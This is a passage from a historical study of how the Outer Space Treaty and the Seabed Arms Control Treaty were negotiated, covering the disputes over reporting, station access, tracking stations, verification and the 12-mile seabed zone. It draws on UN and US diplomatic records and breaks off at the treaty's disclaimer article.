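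The United Arab Republic had wanted to go further, proposing that space powers give other countries the facilities to take part in exploration and draw practical benefits from it, but this part of its proposal failed. Brazil's delegate welcomed the new wording but said it was not enough on its own. He compared space with atomic energy, where all nations shared the risks but very few shared the benefits.

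The U.S. Senate soon showed that the change imposed little obligation on anyone. In hearings in 1967, Senators J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore asked whether Article I would require the United States to open its communications satellites to all countries. Goldberg answered that the article set out general goals and that sharing a particular satellite would require a separate agreement. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then recorded its understanding that the United States could still decide for itself how to share the benefits of its space activities.

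Several delegations worried that the word "appropriation" in Article II was vague. Belgium noted that some delegations read the article as ruling out private property as well as national sovereignty, and that nobody seemed to have contradicted them. France and Australia thought the text did not make this clear, but the subcommittee did not change it. Most delegates also seem to have agreed with France that the freedom to "use" space included exploiting it, for example by extracting minerals from the Moon, though they did not discuss how a state could do this without appropriating anything.

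Japan made two unsuccessful proposals for Article IX, which deals with contamination and harmful experiments. The first was that states should take the greatest care to preserve the natural environment of celestial bodies. Japan suspected that the space powers refused because they feared the rule would restrict them. The second was that a state planning a potentially harmful experiment should notify the Secretary-General in advance. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1966), Morozov agrees that the state must consult others beforehand, but wants it to notify them directly. He says that this would be quicker, and that the Soviet Union does not want the Secretary-General to have any part in applying the treaty.

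Japan then proposed letting states inform either the other parties or the Secretary-General. Morozov refused this as well, although he had just accepted the same choice in Article V for dangers to astronauts, and Japan withdrew the proposal on 4 August. He probably objected because Japan's rule would have made a state announce its own plans, whereas Article V covers hazards that a state discovers in space.

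Several Western countries failed to secure the status they wanted for international organisations. Some European states did their space research jointly, through the European Space Research Organisation, and complained that the Soviet draft gave such bodies the treaty's duties without its benefits. Britain proposed that an organisation that declared its acceptance of the treaty should have the same rights and duties as a state party. Morozov objected that this treated organisations as equal to states. He also saw a loophole, since governments could act through an organisation that had not yet made its declaration. The United States did not push for the British proposal. The compromise, Article XIII, applies the treaty to whatever its parties do through international organisations and leaves practical problems to the states and organisations concerned.

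A few other proposals disappeared or ended up outside the treaty:

- The United Arab Republic wanted states to refrain from broadcasting directly from satellites until there were rules for it. Nearly everyone praised the idea, but Britain raised questions about free speech and the autonomy of broadcasters, and the treaty has no such article.
- Mexico wanted the treaty to fix where outer space begins, to avoid the kind of dispute that states had over territorial waters. The treaty does not do this.
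- India wanted Article VII to make states "absolutely" liable for damage. Australia replied that earlier sessions had found that absolute liability needed exceptions.
- India and Australia wanted to protect the more detailed treaties on rescue and liability that the subcommittee had been drafting for years. The General Assembly dealt with this in the resolution that commended the treaty, by asking COPUOS to continue that work.

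The two powers also disagreed about who could join and how to settle disputes. The American draft was open mainly to members of the UN and its agencies, which would probably have excluded Communist China and East Germany. The Soviet draft was open to all states, which India supported. The United States eventually agreed, on the understanding that this did not amount to recognising any government. India had wanted the Secretary-General to be the depositary, but Morozov argued that the Secretary-General would have to ask the General Assembly which governments counted as states, and the American, British and Soviet governments took the role instead. The Americans wanted states to be able to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, while the Soviets wanted only consultation. Both dropped their clauses to save time, so the treaty has no procedure for settling disputes.

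### Reporting: a duty or a favour?

The American draft required a state to report promptly to the Secretary-General on what it was doing on a celestial body and where, and to publish its findings. The Soviet delegation accepted the idea within days but inserted the words "on a voluntary basis". It pointed to the General Assembly's 1961 resolution, under which states exchanged space information voluntarily. Canada replied that a resolution could set a precedent for reporting without preventing a treaty from making it compulsory. Sweden added that two states in particular had information to give and should therefore be legally required to give it.

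The United Arab Republic proposed a compromise under which a state would report voluntarily but promptly, preferably in advance, and the United Nations would pass the information on at once. The Soviet Union accepted the whole proposal, but the United States accepted only the provision on passing the information on, which became the final sentence of Article XI.

When the subcommittee met again in New York on 12 September, the Americans weakened their proposed reporting requirement. Their new version required reports "to the extent feasible and practicable", a phrase taken from the Antarctic Treaty. Governments would still have a duty to report, but each could judge how far it could comply. Some delegates thought that the Americans had conceded too much. Reporting remained mandatory only for particular dangers, such as hazards to astronauts.

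### Access to stations on the Moon

The American draft required states to keep their stations, equipment and vehicles on celestial bodies open "at all times" to other countries working there. This provision again followed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers inspect any station on the continent. The Soviet delegation accepted open access in principle, provided that visits were reciprocal and the two countries agreed on the time beforehand. Morozov described these conditions as drafting changes, but Goldberg said that prior agreement would amount to a veto.

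The Soviet concern about timing was reasonable, since an unexpected visitor could endanger a crew. Japan and Italy, which often sided with the United States, both proposed ways to protect the crew without giving the host a veto. In September the Americans adopted this approach by removing "at all times" and requiring a visitor to give reasonable advance notice, so that the two sides could consult and take precautions. Goldberg later told the Senate that the Antarctic rules did not entirely suit the Moon, where astronauts depended on their oxygen supply and surface travel was difficult. The United States did not want a Soviet visit that might put its own crew at risk.

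Reciprocity was harder to settle because the Soviet delegation never defined it properly. Dembling and Arons list several meanings that worried other delegates:

- A country that did not want to inspect anyone else's station could refuse all visitors to its own.
- A country with no station on the Moon could not visit anybody's.
- If one country had a single station and another had five, the first might be entitled to see only one of the five.

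Goldberg offered a narrower meaning of "reciprocity," under which a country would have the right to visit whether or not the other side had ever asked to visit it, and would lose that right only if it had turned the other side away. The United States would accept the word if everyone shared this interpretation. The final text includes the word but not this interpretation. Goldberg told the Senate that the delegates had reached such an understanding, and that the need for consultation gave the host no veto. These are American statements about an ambiguous text, and a government that wanted to refuse a visit could still argue for a different reading.

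### The dispute over tracking stations

By mid-September the delegates had nearly agreed on the reporting and access articles, but the Soviet Union refused to approve either until it got its way on tracking stations.

A tracking station has antennas that follow a spacecraft and exchange signals with it. A spacecraft in orbit soon passes out of view of any one station, so a space programme benefits from having stations in many countries. Morozov said that the United States had tracking station agreements with 23 countries, and the Soviet Union wanted a more equal position. Article I of the Soviet draft required parties to give "equal conditions" to states exploring space. Morozov explained in July that if State A let State B build a tracking station, State C should be able to build one there too, although State A could still refuse them both.

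This resembles the most-favoured-nation clause in trade agreements, which obliges a country to give each partner the best terms it has given to any other. Several delegations criticised the idea in Geneva, but few seem to have expected the Soviet Union to delay the treaty over it. On 29 July the Soviet delegation submitted a clearer version, and in September it added that the country asking for facilities would pay the costs.

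Goldberg attacked the proposal at the last meeting, on 16 September, using the same three imaginary states. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966) reports his argument. If State A had given State B a station as part of a wider bargain, it would have to give State C equal facilities, whatever State C offered in return. Because the number of space powers was growing, State A could not know how many such requests it would have to meet. But if it had refused State B, it would owe nothing to anyone. A country that kept its stations for its own programme would also owe nothing, and could still demand help from every country that had cooperated with someone else. Goldberg presumably had the Soviet Union in mind.

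Goldberg's strongest point was that the burden would fall mainly on countries without space programmes. Delegates from such countries agreed. Mexico had said in August that the proposal defined Mexico's obligations clearly but not those of the space powers. Australia warned that states might stay out of the treaty or stop providing tracking facilities. Britain said the proposal rewarded a state for refusing to cooperate. Goldberg named eleven countries that had called the proposal unacceptable, including Brazil, Lebanon and Sweden. Bulgaria, Hungary and Mongolia supported it.

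Morozov replied that the United States wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of those 23 countries for political reasons. He also connected the dispute with reporting, arguing that the American proposals would make the Soviet Union hand over information it had gained at great expense, while countries that used the information for free could refuse to host a Soviet tracking station. His complaint about the imbalance was fair, but his remedy would have taken the decision away from the host countries. Bulgaria's assurance that they could still negotiate the technical details did not answer that objection.

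The session closed that day without a treaty. Lachs, the chairman, said he deeply regretted the outcome. Morozov expected the unsettled articles to go to the full committee and then to the General Assembly.

### The settlement in the autumn

The United States and the Soviet Union continued to negotiate in private and consulted countries that had American tracking stations. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the last weeks of the talks summarises Goldberg's report of 30 November. It lists four unresolved legal problems, including rescue and the definition of outer space. Tracking is not among them, so the two sides may have settled it by then. It is not clear why the Soviet Union gave way.

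Article X keeps the language of equality but drops the obligation the Soviet Union had wanted. A state must "consider on a basis of equality any requests" from other parties to observe the flight of their space objects. The states concerned then decide by agreement whether and how to provide observation facilities. A state must therefore give each request a fair hearing, but it may refuse. Goldberg explained this reading to the General Assembly's political committee in December, and nobody challenged it. Dembling and Arons conclude that the Soviet Union had essentially accepted the American position. They worked for NASA, which had an interest in that outcome, but the treaty's text supports their conclusion.

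Once the two sides had agreed on Article X, they could also approve the articles on reporting and access. On the morning of 8 December, Johnson and Goldberg discussed by phone how to announce the agreement, and the White House released a statement later that day. The General Assembly commended the treaty on 19 December.

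## How did two opposed drafts become the Seabed Arms Control Treaty?

Each superpower gave up one of its main demands in the late summer of 1969. The Soviet Union dropped its plan to demilitarise the seabed and settled for a ban on weapons of mass destruction. The United States accepted a coastal limit of 12 nautical miles instead of three. The two governments tabled a joint draft on 7 October 1969 and revised it three times, the last time on 1 September 1970. In those eleven months other governments won a fuller article on verification, a route to the UN Security Council and a promise of further talks, but they failed to widen the ban or secure a right to look inside a suspicious installation.

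### The two opening drafts

The Soviet Union tabled its draft on 18 March 1969, the day the Geneva committee reconvened. According to the clause-by-clause account in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook (SIPRI, 1970), the draft banned weapons of mass destruction, military bases, fortifications and any other military object beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Installations on the seabed would be open to other parties on the basis of reciprocity, a term that had caused much trouble in the space talks. Beacons and communications equipment were allowed if they had "no direct military purpose", but the Soviet delegation never explained what that meant.

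The American draft followed on 22 May, one day before the committee's spring recess. *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), sent on 13 May, explains that Washington was hurrying because it did not want the session to end with only a Soviet text before the committee. The NATO allies had nine days to comment on the draft.

The American draft banned only fixed nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, along with their fixed launching platforms, and it applied only beyond three miles from the coast. Parties could observe one another's activities but had no right to inspect them. According to the cable, the word "fixed" preserved the option of mobile systems, and the three-mile band left enough room for research and development. The draft also let an ally host American nuclear weapons on the seabed in its own territorial waters, which American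 diplomats could confirm if asked.

The UN General Assembly had already called for the seabed to be reserved for peaceful purposes, but the two governments disagreed about what that required. The non-aligned states and the Soviet Union took "peaceful" to mean non-military, a stricter reading than the Soviets had been willing to accept for orbit in 1966. The United States said military activity was lawful unless a specific agreement prohibited it.

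Each side also claimed that its own draft would be easier to verify. The Soviet delegation argued that states with no military equipment on the seabed would have no secrets to hide from inspectors. The Americans replied that inspectors would then have to decide whether every object on the seabed was military. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reports the American case that nuclear installations would be easier to spot because they would be large and hard to build in secret, and that no state would break the treaty for one or two weapons. The Soviet argument held only if states cleared the seabed of military equipment, which the United States had no intention of doing.

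Officials in Washington disagreed about inspection. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972* includes advice from April 1969 in which Defense Department officials warned that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) wanted an inspection article because the Soviet draft had one. The U.S. draft of May 1969 left the article out. The official explanation was that entering even one installation at great depth would be dangerous and expensive, and might require specially built equipment.

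### The listening equipment on the ocean floor

The Soviet draft would have outlawed equipment that the United States already had in the water. The best-known system, Caesar, used hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the Atlantic continental shelf, about 600 feet down. Cables carried the sound to shore, where the Navy could estimate a submarine's position. The system proved useful during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Navy expanded it. In 1964 the Navy added Colossus, a row of upward-looking sonars on the same cables, 5 to 15 per mile. Computers on land separated submarine sounds from background noise.

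Caesar only listened, but its companion, Artemis, also used a converted tanker, the *Mission Capistrano*, to send out powerful low-frequency sound in the Atlantic. Receivers on the seabed and at the surface picked up the echoes. Caesar and Artemis were both part of the Navy's Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS. Seabed sensors had an advantage over a ship's sonar because the Navy could fix them in known positions, spread over a long distance.

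Estimates of the cost of American underwater surveillance varied widely. One published figure put procurement at $177 million through fiscal year 1968, while Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, cited an "informed guess" of about $400 million a year. The US Navy was also designing manned stations for depths of 6,000 feet, and one proposal was to use them as hidden listening posts. Most of this information comes from American publications, since the Soviet Union published almost nothing on the subject. SIPRI thought the Soviet navy might have its own detection systems.

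Most members of the Geneva committee wanted the widest possible ban. They argued that if conventional weapons on the seabed had little military value, as the United States said, the country would lose little by banning them too, and that the treaty could make an exception for surveillance equipment. The Americans had no good answer except that a major naval power would not accept a ban on all military activity.

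Canada worked out a detailed compromise. It would have banned weapons of mass destruction more than 12 miles offshore, along with any other weapon or base from which a state could attack another's territory. It would also have banned devices for disabling another state's surveillance equipment. Canada had an interest in protecting such equipment because it reportedly shared a detection system called Nutmeg with the United States. Canada also wanted a security zone extending 200 miles beyond the first 12, where only the coastal state, or a state with its consent, could carry out defensive activities. Nigeria thought 50 miles would be enough. Japan proposed a treaty with no coastal exemption.

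### The bargain over twelve miles

On 19 August 1969 the Soviet co-chairman, Roshchin, presented a new draft that banned only weapons of mass destruction, on condition that the United States accept the 12-mile zone. The offer soon became public, and on 27 August the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Seabed Weapons Treaty Hopes* (1969) that observers thought the Soviet side was using publicity to pressure Washington.

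Moscow's reasons for changing its position are unclear. Its delegates said that banning the most dangerous weapons was the quickest way to make progress. American officials guessed that Moscow wanted to show support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which commits its parties to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. A Soviet journal's account of the talks in January 1970 left out the change.

Gerard Smith, the director of ACDA, wanted to accept quickly. Smith (1969) argued in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* that Moscow had given up "a strong propaganda advantage" and might take it back if Washington hesitated. He also thought the Geneva committee needed a success, or else the many UN members without a seat might challenge its small membership and its control by the two powers. Most American allies and most of the committee preferred 12 miles to three.

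The Defense Department objected to conceding 12 miles in the seabed treaty because it feared this would weaken the American bargaining position on straits. A strait less than 24 miles wide has no high seas in the middle if the countries on both sides claim 12 miles of territorial water, and the United States wanted a guarantee that its ships and aircraft could still pass freely. Smith answered that the zone served only an arms-control purpose and that both drafts contained broad disclaimers about other maritime claims.

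The State Department's Legal Adviser, John Stevenson, supported Smith. He wrote in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* that the two powers were already working together towards a conference that would set 12 miles as the maximum territorial sea and protect passage through straits. So the United States was conceding a limit that it wanted in another negotiation anyway. The Soviet concession looks larger, at least on paper, because it allowed most of what the March draft had banned.

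Washington sent its counter-draft to the allies on 11 September. It accepted the 12-mile width, but the US State Department attached conditions to several other changes:

- It would accept the phrase "right to verify" only if the negotiating record made clear that this meant observation. No state would have to open an installation or disclose lawful activities.
- It would drop the word "fixed" if the record said that submarines could still anchor or rest on the bottom. Vehicles that could only crawl along the seabed would fall under the ban.
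- It wanted to measure the 12 miles from the low-water line everywhere. The Soviet Union claimed large marginal seas, such as the White Sea, as internal waters, and the Americans did not want these to escape the treaty.

The first two conditions became part of the negotiating record, but the third did not. The joint draft required the zone to be measured under the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone and international law. The two powers had argued about measurement in private, although SIPRI wrote in 1970 that they had never argued about it. Washington seems to have let the matter drop.

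### The joint draft and its three revisions

Roshchin and the American co-chairman, James Leonard, presented the joint draft on 7 October. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969) contains both speeches. Leonard said that the ban covered nuclear mines anchored to the seabed but allowed peaceful nuclear explosions and research facilities. He called the text a recommendation and said the two governments would consider changes, although both hoped to send an agreed treaty to the General Assembly that autumn.

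The table shows how three provisions changed across the joint texts. The last column lists the governments that pressed for the changes, though others often supported them.

| Text | Geographical zone | Verification | Security Council | Who pressed for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1969 | Ban starts at the "maximum contiguous zone", 12 miles from the coast | Parties may verify without interfering, alone or with another party's help, and must consult over doubts | No provision | First joint text |
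| 30 October 1969 | Ban also applies inside 12 miles, except to the coastal state | No substantial change | Parties may refer a serious question if consultation fails | Britain on the zone; Mongolia, among others, on the Council |
| 23 April 1970 | "Seabed zone" replaces "contiguous zone"; territorial waters also exempt | Separate steps for observation, consultation and agreed inspection; inquiries if nobody knows who owns an object | Any one party may refer the question, and the Council may act | Argentina on the zone; Canada and Brazil on verification |
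| 1 September 1970 | No substantial change | Names coastal states among those entitled to take part; adds a report to all parties and a mention of UN procedures | No substantial change | Canada, Brazil and the non-aligned states |

The first joint draft, in October, had a gap close to shore. Many countries claimed only three miles of territorial sea, but the ban started at 12. Another state could have placed nuclear weapons four or five miles from their beaches without breaking the treaty. Washington had drafted a paragraph in September to prevent this, but the joint draft did not include it. Britain then suggested that a state should be free to place weapons only within its own zone. A revision later that month came close to this by exempting only the coastal state.

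In the April text, the co-chairmen followed an Argentine proposal and replaced the contiguous zone with a new "seabed zone", mainly to keep the treaty out of the wider dispute over maritime claims. The new wording exempted the coastal state and also the seabed under its territorial waters, so a nuclear power could again place weapons there with that state's permission. Washington had wanted this option for its allies in May 1969. Mexico asked the co-chairmen to delete the exemption. They refused, saying that it gave nobody permission and left the coastal state's authority unchanged.

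Referring disputes to the Security Council was less contentious. On 23 October 1969 Mongolia asked for a clause on such referrals, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Fifth Meeting* (1969). Its delegate wanted the Council to act as the guardian of peace, not to run inspections. The co-chairmen added such a clause a week later.

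The October revision made two other changes that members had asked for. The first joint draft had required every nuclear-armed party to approve an amendment, which Pakistan and others called an unfair privilege. The new text required only a majority of all parties. It also provided for a review conference after five years. The United States had proposed a review conference in its May draft but agreed to drop it in September.

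### Canada, Brazil and the demands of coastal states

Canada submitted a working paper on verification the day after the joint draft appeared, and made further proposals at the General Assembly that autumn. Canada asked how a small country could check anything on the deep seabed. It proposed letting states use international procedures, including the good offices of the UN Secretary-General, to get help finding out who owned a suspicious object and inspecting it.

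The Soviet Union rejected any role for the Secretary-General. It recalled events in the Congo earlier in the decade and said that Western countries might use international institutions against other states. Morozov had also objected to giving the Secretary-General a role in the space treaty. The United States, too, considered special international machinery premature, so the April text left it out. Canada's delegate, George Ignatieff, told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that his government would have preferred some reference to it.

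Canada gained more on consultation and inspection. The October drafts had given parties a general right to verify and a duty to consult. The April text, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, divided the process into steps and set out what to do if nobody knew who owned an object. It also let states in the region join the consultations. Brazil had worked on these questions since August 1969 and had made its own compromise proposals.

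Coastal states worried that a hostile state could use verification as a pretext to spy on an oil installation, for example, or look for minerals on someone else's continental shelf. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed* (1975) groups their demands under three headings: their rights over the shelf, a part in verification, and international machinery to carry it out. Brazil and Canada wanted coastal states to be notified of any verification on their shelves and to have a right to take part.

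The United States opposed giving coastal states a right to join every verification because it could restrict ordinary navigation. A coastal state would not know whether a ship on the high seas was checking for weapons or doing something else, so it might claim the power to stop and question ships over its shelf. The Americans also doubted that anyone could secretly exploit another country's minerals during an inspection. This argument was weaker than the first, since the coastal states also feared spying, which would need much less equipment.

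The final text gave coastal states a right to take part once consultation or inspection began, but no right to advance notice of observation. It also required the inspecting state to respect coastal states' rights to explore and exploit the continental shelf. Sweden wanted coastal states to have the exclusive right to verify within their 12-mile zones. The Soviet Union assured Sweden that the draft already implied this right, but the final text does not state it.

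### Sweden's article and the amendments that failed

The joint draft mentioned further negotiations only in its preamble, which was not binding. On 16 October 1969 Sweden made its best-known proposal, a separate article under which the parties would negotiate in good faith on a more comprehensive ban on military uses of the seabed. The non-aligned states, the Soviet Union's allies and most of America's allies supported it.

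The co-chairmen left the article out of both the October and April revisions. They accepted a version of it only on 1 September 1970, after the non-aligned members had tabled a joint working paper. This version bound the parties to continue negotiations in good faith on "further measures in the field of disarmament for the prevention of an arms race" on the seabed. It was weaker than Sweden's text because it did not commit them to a wider ban on military use, and a state could satisfy it by discussing almost any measure.

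Mexico won an article protecting nuclear-free zones. It was the depositary of the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, including from territorial waters. The seabed draft exempted those waters from its own ban, and Mexico wanted to prevent anyone from treating the exemption as permission to place nuclear weapons there. Under the April text, the seabed treaty did not affect obligations under agreements creating nuclear-free zones.

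Mexico then asked for an explicit promise not to help anyone break the rules of a nuclear-free zone within 12 miles of the coast. The co-chairmen replied that the treaty already forbade parties from inducing others to carry out prohibited activities. This answer was doubtful because the treaty does not prohibit a coastal state from accepting nuclear weapons in its own waters.

Several proposals for a wider ban failed. Ceylon wanted to stop nuclear-armed submarines from resting on the seabed even temporarily. The United Arab Republic wanted to postpone peaceful nuclear explosions there until states could tell them apart from weapons tests. Mexico proposed banning military installations on any state's continental shelf, with exceptions for surveillance, shipping and communications. Canada's proposal for a 200-mile security zone also failed. As a result, a foreign navy could still place conventional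 weapons just outside another country's 12-mile limit.

### How verification works in the final text

The treaty leaves verification to the parties, who may act alone, with another party's help or through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN. It sets out the process in stages:

1. Any party may observe another party's activities on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, as long as it does not interfere with them.
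2. If it still has reasonable doubts, it must consult the state responsible. Other parties in the region, including any coastal state, may join the talks, and so may any other party that asks.
3. If the doubts persist, it must notify the other parties. The states concerned must then cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed", which can include inspecting the suspicious object. The state that started the process sends everyone a report afterwards.
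4. If a serious question remains, a party may refer it to the Security Council.

A suspected state must cooperate, but the words "as may be agreed" mean it does not have to accept any particular inspection. Even if it agrees to one, the treaty does not specify whether inspectors may go inside or only look from outside. The last resort, referral to the Security Council, is also weak against the states most likely to have such weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto a decision there.

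The procedure changes if the object's owner is unknown. The state with doubts must first ask the parties in the region and any others that might know. If an owner comes forward, the consultations go ahead as usual. If not, the state with doubts may inspect the object without anyone's agreement, but it must invite the parties in the region to take part. A state that denied owning an installation would therefore give up its chance to refuse an inspection.

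SIPRI found problems that the drafters had not solved. Under the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, a coastal state may keep foreign ships up to 500 metres away from an oil or gas installation, which could make observation difficult. The article also has no provision for cases where an object's owner becomes known only after an inspection has begun and is not a party to the treaty.

### Whom the verification article helped

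Pakistan's delegate, Ahmed, told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that the first joint draft's verification system was secure for the two superpowers but had "very limited value" for most other countries. Few of them had the equipment to carry out verification themselves. The United States had submersibles that could reach 6,500 feet, while most states at the conference had nothing comparable.

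The treaty lets a state ask another party for help, but no party has to provide it. The United States would not promise assistance because deep searches were expensive and dangerous and there were too few trained crews. It also pointed out that it might be on bad terms with a future party. Some non-aligned governments did not want to depend on a nuclear power to check their own coasts. The final text's reference to UN procedures gave them another possible way to get help, but the UN had no seabed inspectors.

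The article suited the two powers better because each could watch the other with ships and equipment it already had, and neither had to open its installations. This especially helped the United States, because its listening devices were lawful under the treaty and it did not have to disclose where they were. American officials could still reasonably argue that observation alone would find a nuclear base large enough to matter. Observation would be less reliable for finding a small device or a lawful installation that a state had secretly converted.

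Other countries were giving up weapons that they could not have put on the seabed anyway. SIPRI concluded that nobody expected much need for verification, and that the non-aligned states wanted international procedures mainly as a precedent for more important treaties. As a precedent, the vague reference to the UN was worth something to them, but it did little to help a small country that found a suspicious object off its coast.

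### Approval and signature

After the Geneva committee accepted the September text, the two powers began collecting sponsors for a General Assembly resolution commending it. By 19 October 1970 ten delegations were ready to sponsor it, according to the State Department's *Telegram 2548 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1970). They included close allies of both sides as well as Morocco, Pakistan and the United Arab Republic, which had worked with the non-aligned group in the committee. At Washington's request, Ignatieff also approached Ceylon and Malta, according to the State Department's *Telegram 2766 From the Mission to the United Nations*.

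The General Assembly commended the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. FAS lists El Salvador and Peru as the two votes against, and Ecuador and France as the only abstentions. The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 11 February 1971.

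## How was the seabed weapons ban kept apart from the dispute over who owns the seabed?

By the time the United States and the Soviet Union submitted their first seabed drafts in spring 1969, UN members had been arguing for more than a year over who could claim the ocean floor and take its minerals. Malta had raised weapons and ownership together in 1967. The two powers wanted to discuss weapons separately in Geneva, and they later wrote the treaty so that signing it would not commit a government to any view on maritime boundaries. This satisfied most governments, but not some of those with the widest claims.

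### Malta's proposal

On 17 August 1967, Malta asked the General Assembly to add an item on the seabed to its agenda. Its note and memorandum, in the United Nations' *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967), proposed a declaration and a treaty on the seabed "beyond the limits of present national jurisdiction". No state could appropriate this area, and all states would reserve it permanently for peaceful purposes. Profits from its use would go mainly to poor countries. A new international agency would hold the area in trust and control everything that states did there. Malta called the seabed a "common heritage of mankind", meaning that it belonged to no state and that governments should manage it for everyone's benefit.

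By the time Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, introduced the item on 1 November, its title referred only to an "examination of the question". He began his speech, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), by answering an American congressman who had asked who prompted Malta to make the proposal and whether it was speaking for the British. Pardo said that no other country had advised Malta.

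Much of the speech was about minerals, especially manganese nodules, which are potato-shaped lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. Pardo quoted an estimate that the nodules in the Pacific contained enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. He argued that if rich countries mined the nodules without restriction, prices would fall and countries that exported the same metals would lose markets.

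Pardo put both subjects in one item because he expected military use of the seabed to lead to territorial claims. He argued that a state with a base on the ocean floor would have to protect it from spying and harassment, so it would almost inevitably claim jurisdiction over the surrounding seabed and water. International law made such claims easier, because a state could acquire unowned land by occupying it, and needed less control over the land if it was remote. Pardo therefore expected a race to occupy the best sites. He wanted states to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes, as he said they had already done in outer space. This overstated the Outer Space Treaty, which reserves only celestial bodies for peaceful purposes.

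Pardo had a good case that military bases would lead to territorial claims, but that did not mean governments had to settle who owned the minerals before they could ban a particular weapon.

### How the subject was divided

In December 1967 the Assembly set up an Ad Hoc Committee to study the peaceful uses of the seabed. According to Haight's *Ad Hoc Committee on Sea-Bed and Ocean Floor*, it had 35 members: eleven Western countries, seven African, six Latin American, six communist and five Asian. Britain suggested the same year that the ENDC in Geneva should deal with seabed weapons. A British minister told Parliament in February 1969 that the other ENDC members, including both superpowers, had supported the idea (Hansard, 1969).

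American officials saw early on that the two subjects would be hard to separate. The State Department's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* describes a May 1968 discussion of a possible ban on fixed nuclear weapons beyond 12 miles. Paul Nitze, the deputy defence secretary, asked how the ban would affect the law of the sea, on which Washington was preparing a new treaty. William Foster, Smith's predecessor at the arms control agency, thought it would not interfere. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that countries favouring a three-mile territorial sea were "a disappearing breed" and that disagreement over its width should not decide the matter.

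The Ad Hoc Committee finished its work in Rio de Janeiro that August. Sisco told Rusk in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Sisco)* that all the members had endorsed the principle of reserving the deep seabed for peaceful purposes. The American delegation could join them because of its looser reading of "peaceful". It insisted that the ENDC should handle specific arms control measures.

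The committee made less progress on legal principles for the seabed. A Western group won some Asian and African support for a basic statement, but the Latin American members were "immovable" because they feared for their claims to 200 miles of sea. The Soviet bloc refused to endorse any principles.

In December 1968 the Assembly created a permanent 42-member seabed committee. The United States voted for it and the Soviet Union abstained. The committee took over the questions of resources and legal status, but its mandate still included the study of peaceful use, so it could return to the issue of weapons if the Geneva talks made no progress.

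This possibility worried American officials. Before the ENDC met in March 1969, Smith sent the White House a set of options papers in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*. One argument in the seabed paper was that American inaction in Geneva would let the larger committee "seize control of the issue" on worse terms for the United States, and could also hurt the chances of agreement on legal principles. A seabed treaty would give the ENDC something to negotiate and reduce pressure on the United States over a complete nuclear test ban. In a second *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)* (1969), dated 12 March, Smith called the seabed the only subject before the ENDC that appeared negotiable.

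Soviet motives are harder to document. In a disarmament memorandum of 1 July 1968, Moscow had proposed that the seabed be used only for peaceful purposes, and its representatives told the Americans that this could be the next subject for serious talks in Geneva. Moscow probably preferred Geneva for much the same reason as Washington did. It was a co-chairman there, but on the seabed committee it was one of 42 members, many of whom wanted international control of resources.

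Some governments disliked separating the two issues. Sweden had asked the General Assembly in 1968 to consider limits on military uses of the seabed together with joint development of its resources. Its delegate repeated in Geneva in October 1969 that the two questions were closely related. Brazil's delegate, Frazão, said many people wondered whether the joint draft was really a bilateral bargain, which would explain why it paid so little attention to smaller states. He thought it achieved very little disarmament and exposed coastal states to new risks.

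### A boundary that recognised no claims

Any treaty that banned weapons beyond a certain distance from the coast had to specify the distance, and governments could interpret the figure as a limit on territorial waters, which they had not agreed on. The United States recognised three miles, about 40 countries claimed 12, and some Latin American states claimed 200. If a government signed a treaty with a 12-mile line, another government might later cite the signature as acceptance of a 12-mile limit on territorial waters.

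The American options paper shows that this concern was reasonable. Opponents of an early discussion of boundaries made the argument about straits that the Defense Department repeated later that year, and said that wider territorial seas would enclose more than 100 straits. Supporters replied that the United States had already accepted 12-mile zones for fishing and customs without harm. They added that a much narrower limit for weapons would, if it had any effect, weaken new claims based on the width of the continental shelf. Governments that claimed 200 miles had reason to fear that it would weaken their claims too.

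The first joint draft, of October 1969, made the problem worse by referring to the "maximum contiguous zone" in the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Territorial Sea. A contiguous zone is a belt of water in which a coastal state may enforce its customs, immigration and similar rules. Several delegations wanted the phrase removed. Poland pointed out that some countries that might join the seabed treaty had not ratified the convention.

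Article II of the April 1970 revision defined the new "seabed zone" only "for the purpose of this Treaty". The zone had the same 12-mile outer limit as the one in the convention, and states would measure it by the convention's rules, but it gave a coastal state no new rights over ships, fish or oil. The American co-chairman, James Leonard, explained that the drafters had used the convention to settle where to measure from. They included the 12-mile figure to satisfy Ethiopia, India, Morocco, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United Arab Republic.

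The second safeguard was a disclaimer. The first joint draft already had one, and in the April text it became Article IV. Nothing in the treaty supports or prejudices a party's position on:

- existing international conventions, including the one of 1958
- rights or claims that the party itself asserts off its coast
- whether it recognises the claims of other states.

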